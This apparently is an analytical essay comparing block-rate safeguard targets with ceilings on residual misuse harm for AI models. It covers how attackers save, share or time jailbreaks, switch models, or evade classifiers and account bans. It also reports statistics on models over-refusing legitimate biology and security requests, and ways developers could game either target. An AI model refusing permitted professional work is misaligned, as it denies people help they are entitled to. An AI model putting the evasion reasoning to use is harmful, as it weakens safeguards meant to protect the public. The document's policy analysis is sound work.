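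Righetti partly allows for adaptation by raising the rate of attempts when AI makes success more likely, and he suggests that future work could link the two formally. He defends numerical estimates as a supplement to qualitative analysis because they make assumptions visible, and he reports that the literature favors simple models and a wide range of expert opinion. These are reasonable grounds for using the numbers in a decision, but weaker grounds for a rule under which a model passes at 9 expected deaths and fails at 11, because the attackers' response could easily change the estimate by more than that difference.

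### Saving and sharing jailbreaks

Attackers can also choose when to use a jailbreak. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, argues that some may save their best techniques for more capable models. Its simple model assumes that the chance of a jailbreak still working halves every h months and that the value of a working jailbreak grows steadily, by one unit each time AI capability doubles. If doubling takes τ months, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

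U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

and the best time to wait is

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

or zero if that is negative. The post takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from METR's measurements of how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of three months should then use it almost at once. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is about four months, and with a half-life of a year it is about 13 months.

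The post offers no data on whether attackers behave this way. It also assumes a single attacker who uses the jailbreak once and does not worry that a rival will use it first. An angry person may not wait for a better AI model. Still, the argument is a reason not to infer low residual harm from a quiet period. It also suggests that attacks could cluster after the release of a powerful model, whereas Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are spread evenly over the year.

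Sharing a jailbreak gives more people access to it but makes it easier for the developer to discover. Suppose a private jailbreak would last a year, while a published one would reach 50 people and last two weeks. For a fraud that takes two days, publication is much worse, because all 50 people have time to use it. For a biological project that needs three months of help, the private jailbreak is more dangerous, because the developer would block the published one before anyone could finish.

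### Switching to another model

Attackers who cannot break one model's safeguards may switch to a rival model. Suppose an unprotected model raises graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%, strong safeguards bring it back to 1%, and a rival model with weak safeguards raises it to 8%. If every attacker can switch, the safeguards reduce the success rate by only three points, from 11% to 8%, instead of ten. If only half know about the rival model and can use it, the average success rate falls to 4.5%.

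The benefit of one company's safeguards therefore depends partly on its competitors' safeguards, which it does not control. If the rival tightened its safeguards enough that its model gave attackers no help, the first company's safeguards would prevent the full ten-point increase. A developer's residual harm could also rise without any change to its own model, for example if a capable rival left the market and attackers had a stronger reason to break the remaining model.

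Attackers may also switch to a different weapon. Righetti suggests that many would-be bioterrorists quickly give up on biological weapons because explosives and other conventional weapons are easier. If safeguards turn someone away from a virus and that person builds a bomb, the whole expected epidemic toll counts as prevented under a ceiling on epidemic deaths. Under a ceiling on all deaths, the bomb's victims would offset part of that reduction, but it would still be large, since few conventional attacks kill even a small fraction of the 2.5 million people who die in Righetti's average epidemic.

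## Checking harm estimates when no catastrophe has occurred

Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% today and 1.0% if AI crosses his two thresholds. Years without an epidemic reveal very little about whether such figures are right. The chance of going ten years without one is 98.5% if the yearly risk is 0.15% and 90.4% if it is 1%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would be only 52% confident in the lower one after a decade without an epidemic.

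An epidemic would be stronger evidence, since one is about six times as likely within ten years at the higher risk, but a regulator wants to know the risk before an epidemic happens. By the rule of three, it would take about 2,000 years without an epidemic to establish with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 0.15%. Ten such years would establish only that it is below about 26%.

Even the 2,000-year figure holds only if the risk stays the same, and each new model may change it. A year without a catastrophe is evidence about the models attackers could use that year, but weaker evidence about the models they could use the next year.

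### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Regulators of AI misuse cannot shorten the wait this way, because they have only one world to observe. Butler and Finelli add that a failure rate that changes over time requires even more testing, because testers must estimate it separately for each period.

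In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a failure-free period should lead an observer to believe. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that a system lasts a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. Applied to epidemics, this reasoning would give a 9% chance of an attack succeeding in the year after ten quiet ones. Few experts would accept a figure that high, because they have other reasons to think such epidemics are rare. But then the estimate depends almost entirely on those other reasons.

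In the simplest version of the formula that includes prior beliefs, an analyst's average estimate of the yearly risk is 1/b at the start and 1/(b + 10) after ten years without a catastrophe. Here b is a number of years that expresses the analyst's starting belief. An analyst who starts at 0.15% ends at 0.148%, and one who starts at 1% ends at 0.91%, so they disagree almost as much as before.

A good record with earlier products is only weak evidence about a new one. If a method has succeeded all n times it was tried, and the observer had no prior view of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even if a developer could prove that ten models in a row met a harm ceiling, there would still be a one in twelve chance that the eleventh did not. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a model with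 new abilities.

### Checking one factor at a time

A harm estimate is the product of several factors, some of which describe events common enough to measure. About one person in 15 completed the core tasks in the Active Site trial without AI, so a trial with 153 participants could provide useful evidence about novices' skill. The METR post on the trial notes that experts had disagreed strongly about this baseline. Now that it has been measured, a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial would be easier to interpret.

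The other half of the comparison is less certain, because people may learn to use the same models more effectively. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them see why an experiment had failed. Other people may also build tools that make a model more useful, which may take months.

Measuring every factor separately would still not verify their product, because the factors may depend on one another. Butler and Finelli show how large the error can be, using three programs that control a system by majority vote. Each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs will fail together about once in three billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would believe the system over 300 times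 safer than it is.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so another program is also more likely to fail on it.

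Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove a reliability model but can never prove it right at very low failure rates, because the joint failures that matter are too rare to observe. Harm models have the same weakness wherever they multiply one success rate by another, because measuring each rate separately does not show how often the same person succeeds at both steps.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

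Where no experiment is possible, harm estimates come from people's judgement, which a regulator can check by testing the same people on questions whose answers become known. Parry and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the Active Site result before it came in, specifically what share of each group in the study would complete all three core tasks.

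| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Most respondents overestimated the novices' success rate in both conditions, and the error was much larger for the group with AI. Chance could explain the error for the internet group. Only five of its 76 members succeeded, so the 95% interval for its true rate is about 2% to 15%, which includes the overall forecast of 12%. The interval for the AI group is about 1% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' forecast of 16%.

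The superforecasters came closest, but the evidence that they are better at this is weak because none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The virologists' higher forecast for the AI group came nearest to significance (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the ranking of the three groups held in more than 75% of the samples, which leaves a fair chance of a different order.

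The forecasters' ranking also depends on the measure used. Going by the medians, the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while the virologists expected it to raise the rate by a third. The trial found no increase, so the virologists were closer on the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, which matters most for an uplift estimate.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 respondents who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%. Ten of them were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

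Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having learned that the AI group did about five times worse than the median forecast. Given the size of that gap, their estimates of the outbreak risk changed little. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate respondents it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

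The respondents expected outbreak risk to rise less steeply than novices' performance in future trials. They judged that a fivefold uplift would go with roughly a doubling of risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of a trial's participants succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3% if 50% did, so a tenfold rise in success went with about a fourfold rise in risk. They apparently think that most of the danger depends on things other than novices' laboratory skill.

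That may be right, but the trial did not test it, and it remains an opinion about how a measurable quantity relates to one that nobody can measure. Respondents also agreed much more closely in the second survey. They had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some of this agreement may be conformity.

Some of the new forecasts can be scored. The median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have also underestimated AI, which matched a top team of virologists on a written test years before most experts expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Because the same community underestimated the models' knowledge but overestimated how much that knowledge would help novices, no simple correction will fix its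 estimates of risk.

### Does a good record on small questions carry over?

A larger test suggests that accuracy on short-term questions does not show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, in which 38 of 172 questions now have answers. The two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried people were about long-term risks.

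Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who always predicts no epidemic will score very well until one occurs. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which is a good reason to use a panel when estimating the factors in a harm model.

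*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers superforecasters' lower estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe to those of domain experts, partly because of the superforecasters' track records, though it calls the evidence on those records "scant". Tournament results since then weaken that part of the argument.

Old forecasts of terrorism are also hard to score. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. A single 50% forecast is compatible with either outcome, so finding out whether the experts were too pessimistic would take many such forecasts, with clear definitions of what counts as an attack.

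### Near misses at nuclear plants

Events that could have become catastrophes are more common than catastrophes, so they provide more data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed such events, called precursors, at power plants since 1979 (Sattison, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, 2004). In a precursor, part of a chain of events that could severely damage the reactor core occurs, such as the failure of a safety system.

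Analysts place each event in a diagram of possible accident sequences. According to *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, they assign probabilities to operators not recovering from the failures that occurred and to the further failures needed for core damage. They use these to calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage. Then they add up the chances for all events and divide by the years of operation to get a core damage rate for the whole industry.

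Analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports for 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated one case of severe core damage per 430 years of reactor operation. An NRC summary gives a range of roughly 220 to 590 years and names three major contributors, including the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did damage the core. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was about one case per 6,000 years. Sattison attributes the improvement to more reliable systems and added protection, but warns against inferring overall trends from the series because the rules for selecting events and the risk models changed repeatedly.

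The same approach to AI misuse might work as follows, with invented numbers. In one year, investigators find 20 people who got a model's help with a biological plan and were caught before finishing. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic, the cases imply a risk of 0.2% a year. If the chance was 1 in 2,000, they imply 1%. The count is evidence about attempts, but the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic is as uncertain as before, and that chance accounts for the difference between Righetti's two figures.

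Precursors can be more useful for finding gaps in a model. One of the NRC programme's aims is to find accident sequences that existing risk models miss or predict poorly. Similarly, a single well-documented misuse case could expose a gap in a harm model, for instance by showing that attackers use AI for a step the analysts had left out.

The nuclear programme also had unusually good data. The law requires plants to report such events in detail, resident inspectors would notice an omission, and the penalties are severe, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". A plant operator must report a broken pump, but an attacker who finds a jailbreak has every reason to hide it. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) states in a footnote that the programme does not evaluate security-related reports. The programme's record is therefore a precedent for studying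 accidents but not for estimating the risk from deliberate attacks.

### Why records of misuse are biased

Developers can count the misuse attempts they detect, but the count depends on how good their monitoring is. Suppose 200 people try to misuse a model one year and monitoring catches 10% of them, or 20 people. The next year only 100 people try, but better monitoring catches 40% of them, or 40 people. The recorded number doubles even though the number of attempts has halved. Nuclear regulators had a milder version of this problem in 1984, when a new rule required a detailed report of every event involving an emergency reactor shutdown, which changed the set of events that analysts saw.

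Safeguards also change what people attempt. If the number of blocked requests falls after a developer tightens its filters, some attackers may have given up. Others may have learned to make their requests look legitimate, or moved to an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. All three responses lower the number of blocked requests, but only the first clearly reduces residual harm.

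The people in the record are also unlikely to be typical of attackers. Monitoring catches careless attackers more easily than careful ones, so the success rate among detected attackers probably underestimates the rate among undetected ones. Some of the people recorded as attackers will be students, novelists or researchers whose questions sounded alarming, and counting them makes the number of attempts look too large.

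A developer could reduce some of the bias by having testers pose as attackers without warning the monitoring team. If the team catches 10 of 50 planted attempts, it probably misses many real ones too, and the developer can scale up its count of real attempts accordingly. This works only to the extent that the testers behave like real attackers, and testers are least likely to know about the methods that are hardest to detect.

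### Lesser harms that happen often

Fraud and cybercrime happen often enough for changes in their frequency to be measured. In the earlier invented example, 500 gangs completed 5,000 extortions a year. If extortions occur independently, random variation would change the yearly total by about 70, so a 10% rise caused by AI would be noticeable within a year. Showing that AI caused the rise would be difficult, because a change in police work, in victims' willingness to pay or in how many companies report attacks could easily produce a rise of the same size.

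Frequent crimes such as fraud are a good test of the people and methods behind a harm model. If analysts give 90% ranges for next year's fraud losses in ten countries and only five of the ranges contain the true figure, their ranges for epidemics are probably too narrow as well. Analysts can also learn from frequent crimes how quickly criminals adopt new AI models and how long a jailbreak stays in use.

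A model that predicts frequent harms accurately may still be wrong about rare ones. Butler and Finelli warn that of two reliability models, the one that does better at moderate failure rates may do worse at extremely low ones, and that no experiment could reveal this. Accurate predictions of fraud are therefore no evidence that a harm model is right about how a virus spreads or how many people want to release one.

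### Second opinions and sensitivity

When other experts redo an estimate, they can catch slips, such as the different rates of assassination plots in Righetti's main text and appendix. They can also expose disagreement. Righetti notes that Bunn (2006) and Mueller (2009) reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models. Agreement is harder to interpret, because experts who have read the same few case studies may make coinciding errors, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did even though they worked separately. Re-estimation would be more informative if the experts built their own models before seeing the original answer, which Righetti's reviewers did not do.

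Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how far the result moves. With Righetti's point values for the AI scenario, halving the laboratory success rate of science and engineering graduates from 11% to 5.5% lowers the expected number of attacks by about 30%. Moving the graduates' rate of attempts from the bottom to the top of his range, a hundredfold increase, raises the expected number about fourteenfold. His 90% range for deaths per epidemic also spans a factor of 100, and expected deaths change in proportion. The success rate, which a trial can measure, therefore contributes much less to the uncertainty than the rate of attempts and the deaths per epidemic, which a trial can't measure.

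A sensitivity analysis shows a regulator where better evidence would help most and whether the uncertainty matters to the decision. If an AI model's estimated harm exceeds the ceiling at every plausible value of the inputs, the regulator does not need an exact figure. But the ranges of plausible values are themselves judgements, and the analysis cannot reveal a route to harm that the estimate omits.

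### Which terms evidence can settle

| Term in the harm model | What evidence can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Success at one task, with and without AI | Validate it by experiment | Holds for the people, models and laboratory in the trial |
| Harmful requests per day | Validate it roughly from chat logs | Attackers may work differently from volunteers |
| Evasion cost | Set an upper bound | An attacker may know a faster method than the testers |
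| Attempts per year at rare attacks | Set a lower bound from confirmed cases | Most abandoned plots stay secret |
| Total yearly risk | Set a loose upper bound from quiet years | The risk changes with each model |
| Success across a whole attack | Inform a judgement | Nobody knows how success at one step relates to success at the next |
| Extra attempts that AI inspires | Inform a judgement | Safeguards and publicity change attackers' behaviour |
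| Deaths from an engineered epidemic | Inform a judgement | No comparable event has occurred |

A residual-harm target is easier to check for fraud and common cyberattacks, because victims' records can provide usable figures for attempts and damage. For epidemics, nobody can validate the terms that most affect the estimate of total harm.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and maintained that the basic limit still held, although faster computers had made much longer tests possible. They recommended that anyone making a claim also state their confidence in it. Under a ceiling of 10 expected deaths a year, a developer would have to report its confidence of meeting the ceiling, say 70%, and the regulator would have to decide whether that is enough. Where the evidence cannot support the confidence required, Littlewood and Strigini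 see three honest options: keep the system out of use, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less demanding requirement and openly defend that as a political choice about acceptable risk.

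## Which defences each target rewards

A developer with a fixed safety budget will spend it differently under the two targets. A safeguard-performance target requires defences that raise the safeguards' score, while a residual-harm target allows anything that lowers expected harm in the harm model. The table compares nine defences under both targets. Here, a block-rate test sends forbidden requests and counts how many the safeguards stop.

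| Defence | Effect in the harm model | Does a block-rate test register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Raises E(r), the time needed to get answers past the safeguards | Yes |
| Input and output classifiers | Raise E(r) | Yes |
| Account bans and identity checks | Raise E(r) by the time it takes to get new accounts; may lower a, the number of attempts | No, unless testers lose time for each ban |
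| Fast patching | Raises E(r), because each jailbreak works for a shorter time | Only if the test continues while repairs are made |
| Bounties | Raise E(r) by speeding up patching | No, and they add to the list of known failures |
| Data retention and monitoring | Raise E(r), or end an attempt altogether | No |
| Access limited to vetted users | Lowers a for the less restricted version of the model | No, and the less restricted version scores worse |
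| Gene-synthesis screening | Lowers the chance of success, with or without AI | No |
| Hardening of software and infrastructure | Lowers the chance of success or D, the damage per success | No |

Clymer and colleagues explain that defences outside the model belong in different terms from the developer's own safeguards because these defences reduce what an attacker can achieve after evading the safeguards, but do not make the safeguards harder to evade. One example is using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Screening orders for synthetic DNA works in a similar way.

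Some of the differences in the table arise because the score is a block rate. A test that measures the effort needed to evade safeguards can include bans, as the separate ban test in Clymer and colleagues' safety case does. No test of the model can measure the effect of DNA screening, whatever score it uses.

### Defences that take effect over weeks

A block-rate test ends when the model answers or refuses, but monitoring, bans and repairs take effect later. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for business customers whose data it had not previously kept. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For instance, someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, or run a long espionage campaign in which each request looks ordinary.

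Retention has a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and to threaten its business, especially if competitors did not follow. A competitor that kept no data could get the same score in a block-rate test, so a block-rate target gives companies no reason to accept this cost. Under a harm ceiling, a company could get credit for the attackers it expects retention to help it catch.

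How many attackers retention catches depends on how long their attacks take. If monitoring needs two weeks to identify an attacker, someone with a 60-day project loses access early on, but someone who needs the model for two days has already finished. Retention is therefore more effective against slow biological projects than against quick data theft.

Patching also works best against slow attacks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) predicts that highly effective public jailbreaks will be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. Suppose an attacker needs help on 20 separate days and a jailbreak works one day in ten. The project then takes about 200 days, far longer than most of the novices in the earlier example would persist. Yet a block-rate test run on a day when the jailbreak works would record a complete failure. Most of the benefit disappears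 if the attacker can ask every question on the same day. Anthropic's figure is also an expectation rather than a measurement.

Patching is hard to test directly because testers may find too few jailbreaks to patch. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variations of each jailbreak they find and giving them to other members of the red team. The developer can then observe how much further each variation gets before a patch stops it.

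Bounties help the developer find jailbreaks before attackers do. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. At the top rate, a skilled tester who needs 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A generous bounty could count against a developer under a rule that allows no known universal jailbreaks, because it brings in more reports. In a harm estimate, those reports would count as a benefit if the developer fixed the jailbreaks quickly.

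### The same budget spent on classifiers or bans

The invented example from the harm model shows how much the two targets can differ. After the new jailbreak, the safeguards delay each attacker by only 10 days. Suppose attackers spend five of those days getting requests past a classifier that blocks 90% of tries, and the other five replacing one banned account. The developer can make only one improvement.

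A better classifier would block 95% of tries instead of 90%, so attackers would need twice as many tries per answer and the five days would become ten. Faster bans would leave the block rate at 90% but close each account after two and a half days' worth of help instead of ten. An attacker who needs 20 days' worth would have to replace seven accounts instead of one, which would take 35 days. As in the original example, each extra day makes one more attacker in a hundred give up.

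| | Tries blocked | Total delay | Attackers who persist | Marginal risk, deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 90% | 10 days | 40% | 54 |
| Better classifier | 95% | 15 days | 35% | 46 |
| Faster bans | 90% | 40 days | 10% | 6 |

The developer has to buy the classifier to reach a pass mark of 95%, but the faster bans to stay within a ceiling of 10 additional deaths. A regulator who uses the score would approve an assistant that adds 46 deaths a year and reject one that adds 6. In this example, a regulator who prefers scores could avoid that mistake by choosing a better one, with a pass mark of 30 days' delay.

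The result depends on how long attackers take to get a new account. If they can replace an account in half a day, the faster bans leave marginal risk at about 56 deaths and the better classifier leaves it at about 53, so the classifier becomes the better choice. Such quick replacement is plausible. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempted misuse that involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers, and an attacker who buys a stolen login may never face an identity check. A developer under a harm ceiling would therefore have to measure how long attackers take to replace an account, while a block-rate target gives it no reason to do so.

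### The cost of wider blocking

A developer can also raise its block rate by blocking more doubtful requests, without improving the classifier. Anthropic does this deliberately and calls the harmless requests it blocks a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that a new classifier, which blocks one reported technique over 99% of the time, also flags more harmless coding requests.

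In an experiment described in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, researchers retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, then tested it on later attacks from the same red-teaming data. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A target based only on attacks would include the twentyfold improvement but not the additional blocked biology questions.

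A safeguard can refuse very few queries overall and still block many of a small profession's legitimate ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic system that would have refused 0.05% of the queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, compared with 0.38% for the company's first published version. The 0.05% includes any queries that really were harmful. If advanced biology made up 0.2% of queries, blocking a fifth of those biology queries would add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate.

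Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reports an early figure from Anthropic that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Nobody had independently checked this figure, and it is not comparable with the 0.05% because a session can contain many queries.

Models can refuse legitimate requests from security workers because they use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a US college competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of all requests, 34.3% of those for analysing malware and 43.8% of those for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before attackers can use them. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared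 with 11.6% of the others, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

The three models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. Whatever the exact rates, system hardening reduces attackers' chances of success, so a model that refuses to help with it may add to the harm its safeguards are meant to prevent. A good harm estimate would include that effect, but none of the harm models described so far does.

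Safeguards hindered researchers most when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so by Anthropic's account Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. Users still get an answer from the weaker model, which hinders them less than an outright refusal would.

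Anthropic justified the broad block on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic, not that it had to reach a certain score. A strict harm ceiling could therefore lead to the same over-blocking, especially if the developer is unsure which requests are dangerous. Neither target directly rewards a developer for helping a legitimate researcher. The main difference is that a harm ceiling lets the developer stop blocking requests that add no harm, or make up for a looser classifier with another defence.

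A block-rate target could require blocking that serves little purpose. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked all the prompts from an internal trial about planning an attack, and 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on WMDP because the test leaves out the questions most directly related to the threat. A rule requiring 99% would have made the company block about another third of the questions, with no clear gain in safety.

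Better classifiers can reduce the conflict between blocking attackers and helping everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted several of their classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, then compared how well they resisted attacks. This meant no classifier could score better just by blocking more. Their final system needed about 3.5% as much additional computing power as the previous generation. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

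A regulator could similarly combine a pass mark with a limit on false positives. The limit should apply separately to groups such as biologists and security staff, because an overall limit of 0.1% would let a developer block nearly everything a small profession asks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating cyber requests on their potential for harm, their defensive benefit, and how often legitimate users make them. Such ratings could help a regulator decide which refusals to count as mistakes.

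Developers can also give vetted users a less restricted version of a model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* does this for selected institutions, because the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* similarly describes Fable 5.1 as open to everyone and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, as available only through trusted access programmes.

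If every version of a model had to block 99% of forbidden requests, it would be illegal to offer vetted users a version designed to help with some of them. A regulator that limited estimated harm instead could allow that version on the grounds that few attackers would pass the vetting. The estimate would also have to include attackers who steal an approved user's login, which would give them the weaker safeguards without a jailbreak.

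### Credit for defences that others run

The objection to crediting outside defences is that a developer could pass because of work it neither pays for nor controls. In the invented example, the toll after the new jailbreak is 64 deaths a year with the assistant and 10 without it, so the assistant adds 54. Suppose the attack requires synthetic DNA, and suppliers introduce screening that stops nine in ten attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI. The two tolls fall to 6.4 and 1, so marginal risk is 5.4 deaths a year and the assistant meets a ceiling of 10 even though its safeguards are still broken.

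If the screening weakens and stops only half of the attacks, marginal risk rises to 27 and the same assistant fails the target. The developer may not learn of the change until someone has exploited it. The developer also has less reason to repair its own safeguards while the screening works, so a failure at the DNA suppliers would expose people to both weaknesses at once.

The reply is that ignoring outside defences leads developers to spend money where it does less good. Suppose the developer could fund screening that stops half of all attacks, and that this would cost the same as the better classifier. The classifier would prevent 8 deaths a year and the screening 32. Without the screening, five of those 32 people would die even if the assistant did not exist, so only 27 of the prevented deaths count towards a ceiling on marginal risk. That is still more than three times as many as for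 the classifier, while a robustness score does not count the screening at all.

Both arguments seem right, but they concern different decisions. An estimate of how dangerous an assistant is will be wrong unless it includes the screening that exists. Whether the developer deserves credit for that screening is a question about incentives. A regulator could publish one set of assumptions about outside defences for every developer to use, and give individual credit only for improvements that a developer has funded and an outsider has verified. Companies that paid for the same programme would have to divide the credit. The regulator could also require a minimum standard for the developer's own safeguards, in case the outside defence suddenly fails.

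With current evidence, it would be difficult to separate the effect of model safeguards from that of DNA screening, because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated only the combined effect of the two.

The line between inside and outside is also becoming less clear. Anthropic plans to introduce an enterprise system in late 2026 that lets large customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software looks for signs of misuse and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond. No Anthropic employee has to review the warnings. Anthropic controls the detection, but the reduction in harm depends partly on how quickly the customer's staff act. A harm estimate would need data on those response times, which Anthropic may not have.

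Clymer and colleagues mention an even broader claim for credit but leave it out of their safety case. A developer might argue that its model strengthens society's defences so much that releasing it is safe overall, even if some people misuse it. A model that finds and repairs software vulnerabilities could plausibly have that effect. The developer would have to show that defenders use the model for this and install the repairs before attackers exploit the same weaknesses. Frequent refusals to help with system hardening would count against the argument.

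### Scores and the developer's responsibility

One argument for scores is that they hold a developer responsible for something it controls. A developer chooses its own classifiers and can improve them without waiting for DNA suppliers, police forces or its competitors. If it misses the pass mark, it knows what to fix. Outsiders can repeat the test. A rise in the number of people attempting attacks could get a developer penalised under a harm ceiling, but it would not excuse a failed test.

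But the developer may fully control something that has little effect on harm. Raising Model B's block rate from 90% to 99% in the opening example would prevent no deaths, and halving the number of break-ins in the extortion example prevented no damage.

A regulator can reduce this waste by taking account of what other models can already do when it chooses the forbidden requests. Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Fable 5 aim to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. Anthropic expects to allow many requests to find vulnerabilities that those models can easily find, since defenders need to fix them, although it still blocks a large fraction of lower-risk requests as part of the safety margin. A block-rate test that made the same distinction would give less credit for withholding help that attackers can already get. The regulator would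 also have to revise the list of forbidden requests whenever a competitor released a more capable model.

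## How each target can be gamed

Gaming a target means meeting it without providing the protection it is meant to ensure. A developer could meet a safeguard-performance target by training its model to refuse the exact requests in a test, even if the model still answers those requests when they are reworded. It could meet a residual-harm target by counting fewer attackers in its harm estimate, without changing the model or its safeguards.

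*What's measured is what matters*, a study of targets in England's public health service, points out that target regimes treat the part of performance they measure as standing for the whole. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* lists four situations that outsiders cannot tell apart when an organisation reports meeting its targets. Performance may be good everywhere, or good only where it is measured. The organisation may have met the target while acting against its purpose, which the article calls "hitting the target and missing the point". Or it may have missed the target and used ambiguity to hide the failure.

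Honest error can produce the same false pass. An analyst who underestimates the number of attackers is not gaming the target if they would have chosen the same figure with no ceiling to meet. Intent is hard to prove, but the direction of the mistakes is some evidence of it, because honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look too dangerous, whereas gaming always favours the developer. If ten independent judgement calls were each equally likely to err either way, all ten would favour the developer only about once in a thousand cases.

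Selection can also bias an estimate without anyone slanting it. Suppose a developer estimates the harm from five versions of its safeguards and releases the version with the lowest estimate. That version may be the safest, but its estimate is more likely than the others to be too low.

### Openings in a harm model

Koessler and colleagues warn that a ceiling on risk gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Estimating risk is uncertain and subjective enough that a company could get the result it wants with "an added veneer of plausibility".

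The number of attackers depends on what counts as an attempt. For ricin, the number of recorded incidents and some experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, so a developer could cite a source for either figure.

The choice of baseline can also lower the estimate, because a model adds less uplift when the baseline includes a stronger rival model. Koessler and colleagues add that a baseline might include models that competitors are expected to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

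A developer can also leave out scenarios, sometimes by making a choice that looks like an accounting convention. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month limit on when harm must occur would fit the business year but exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

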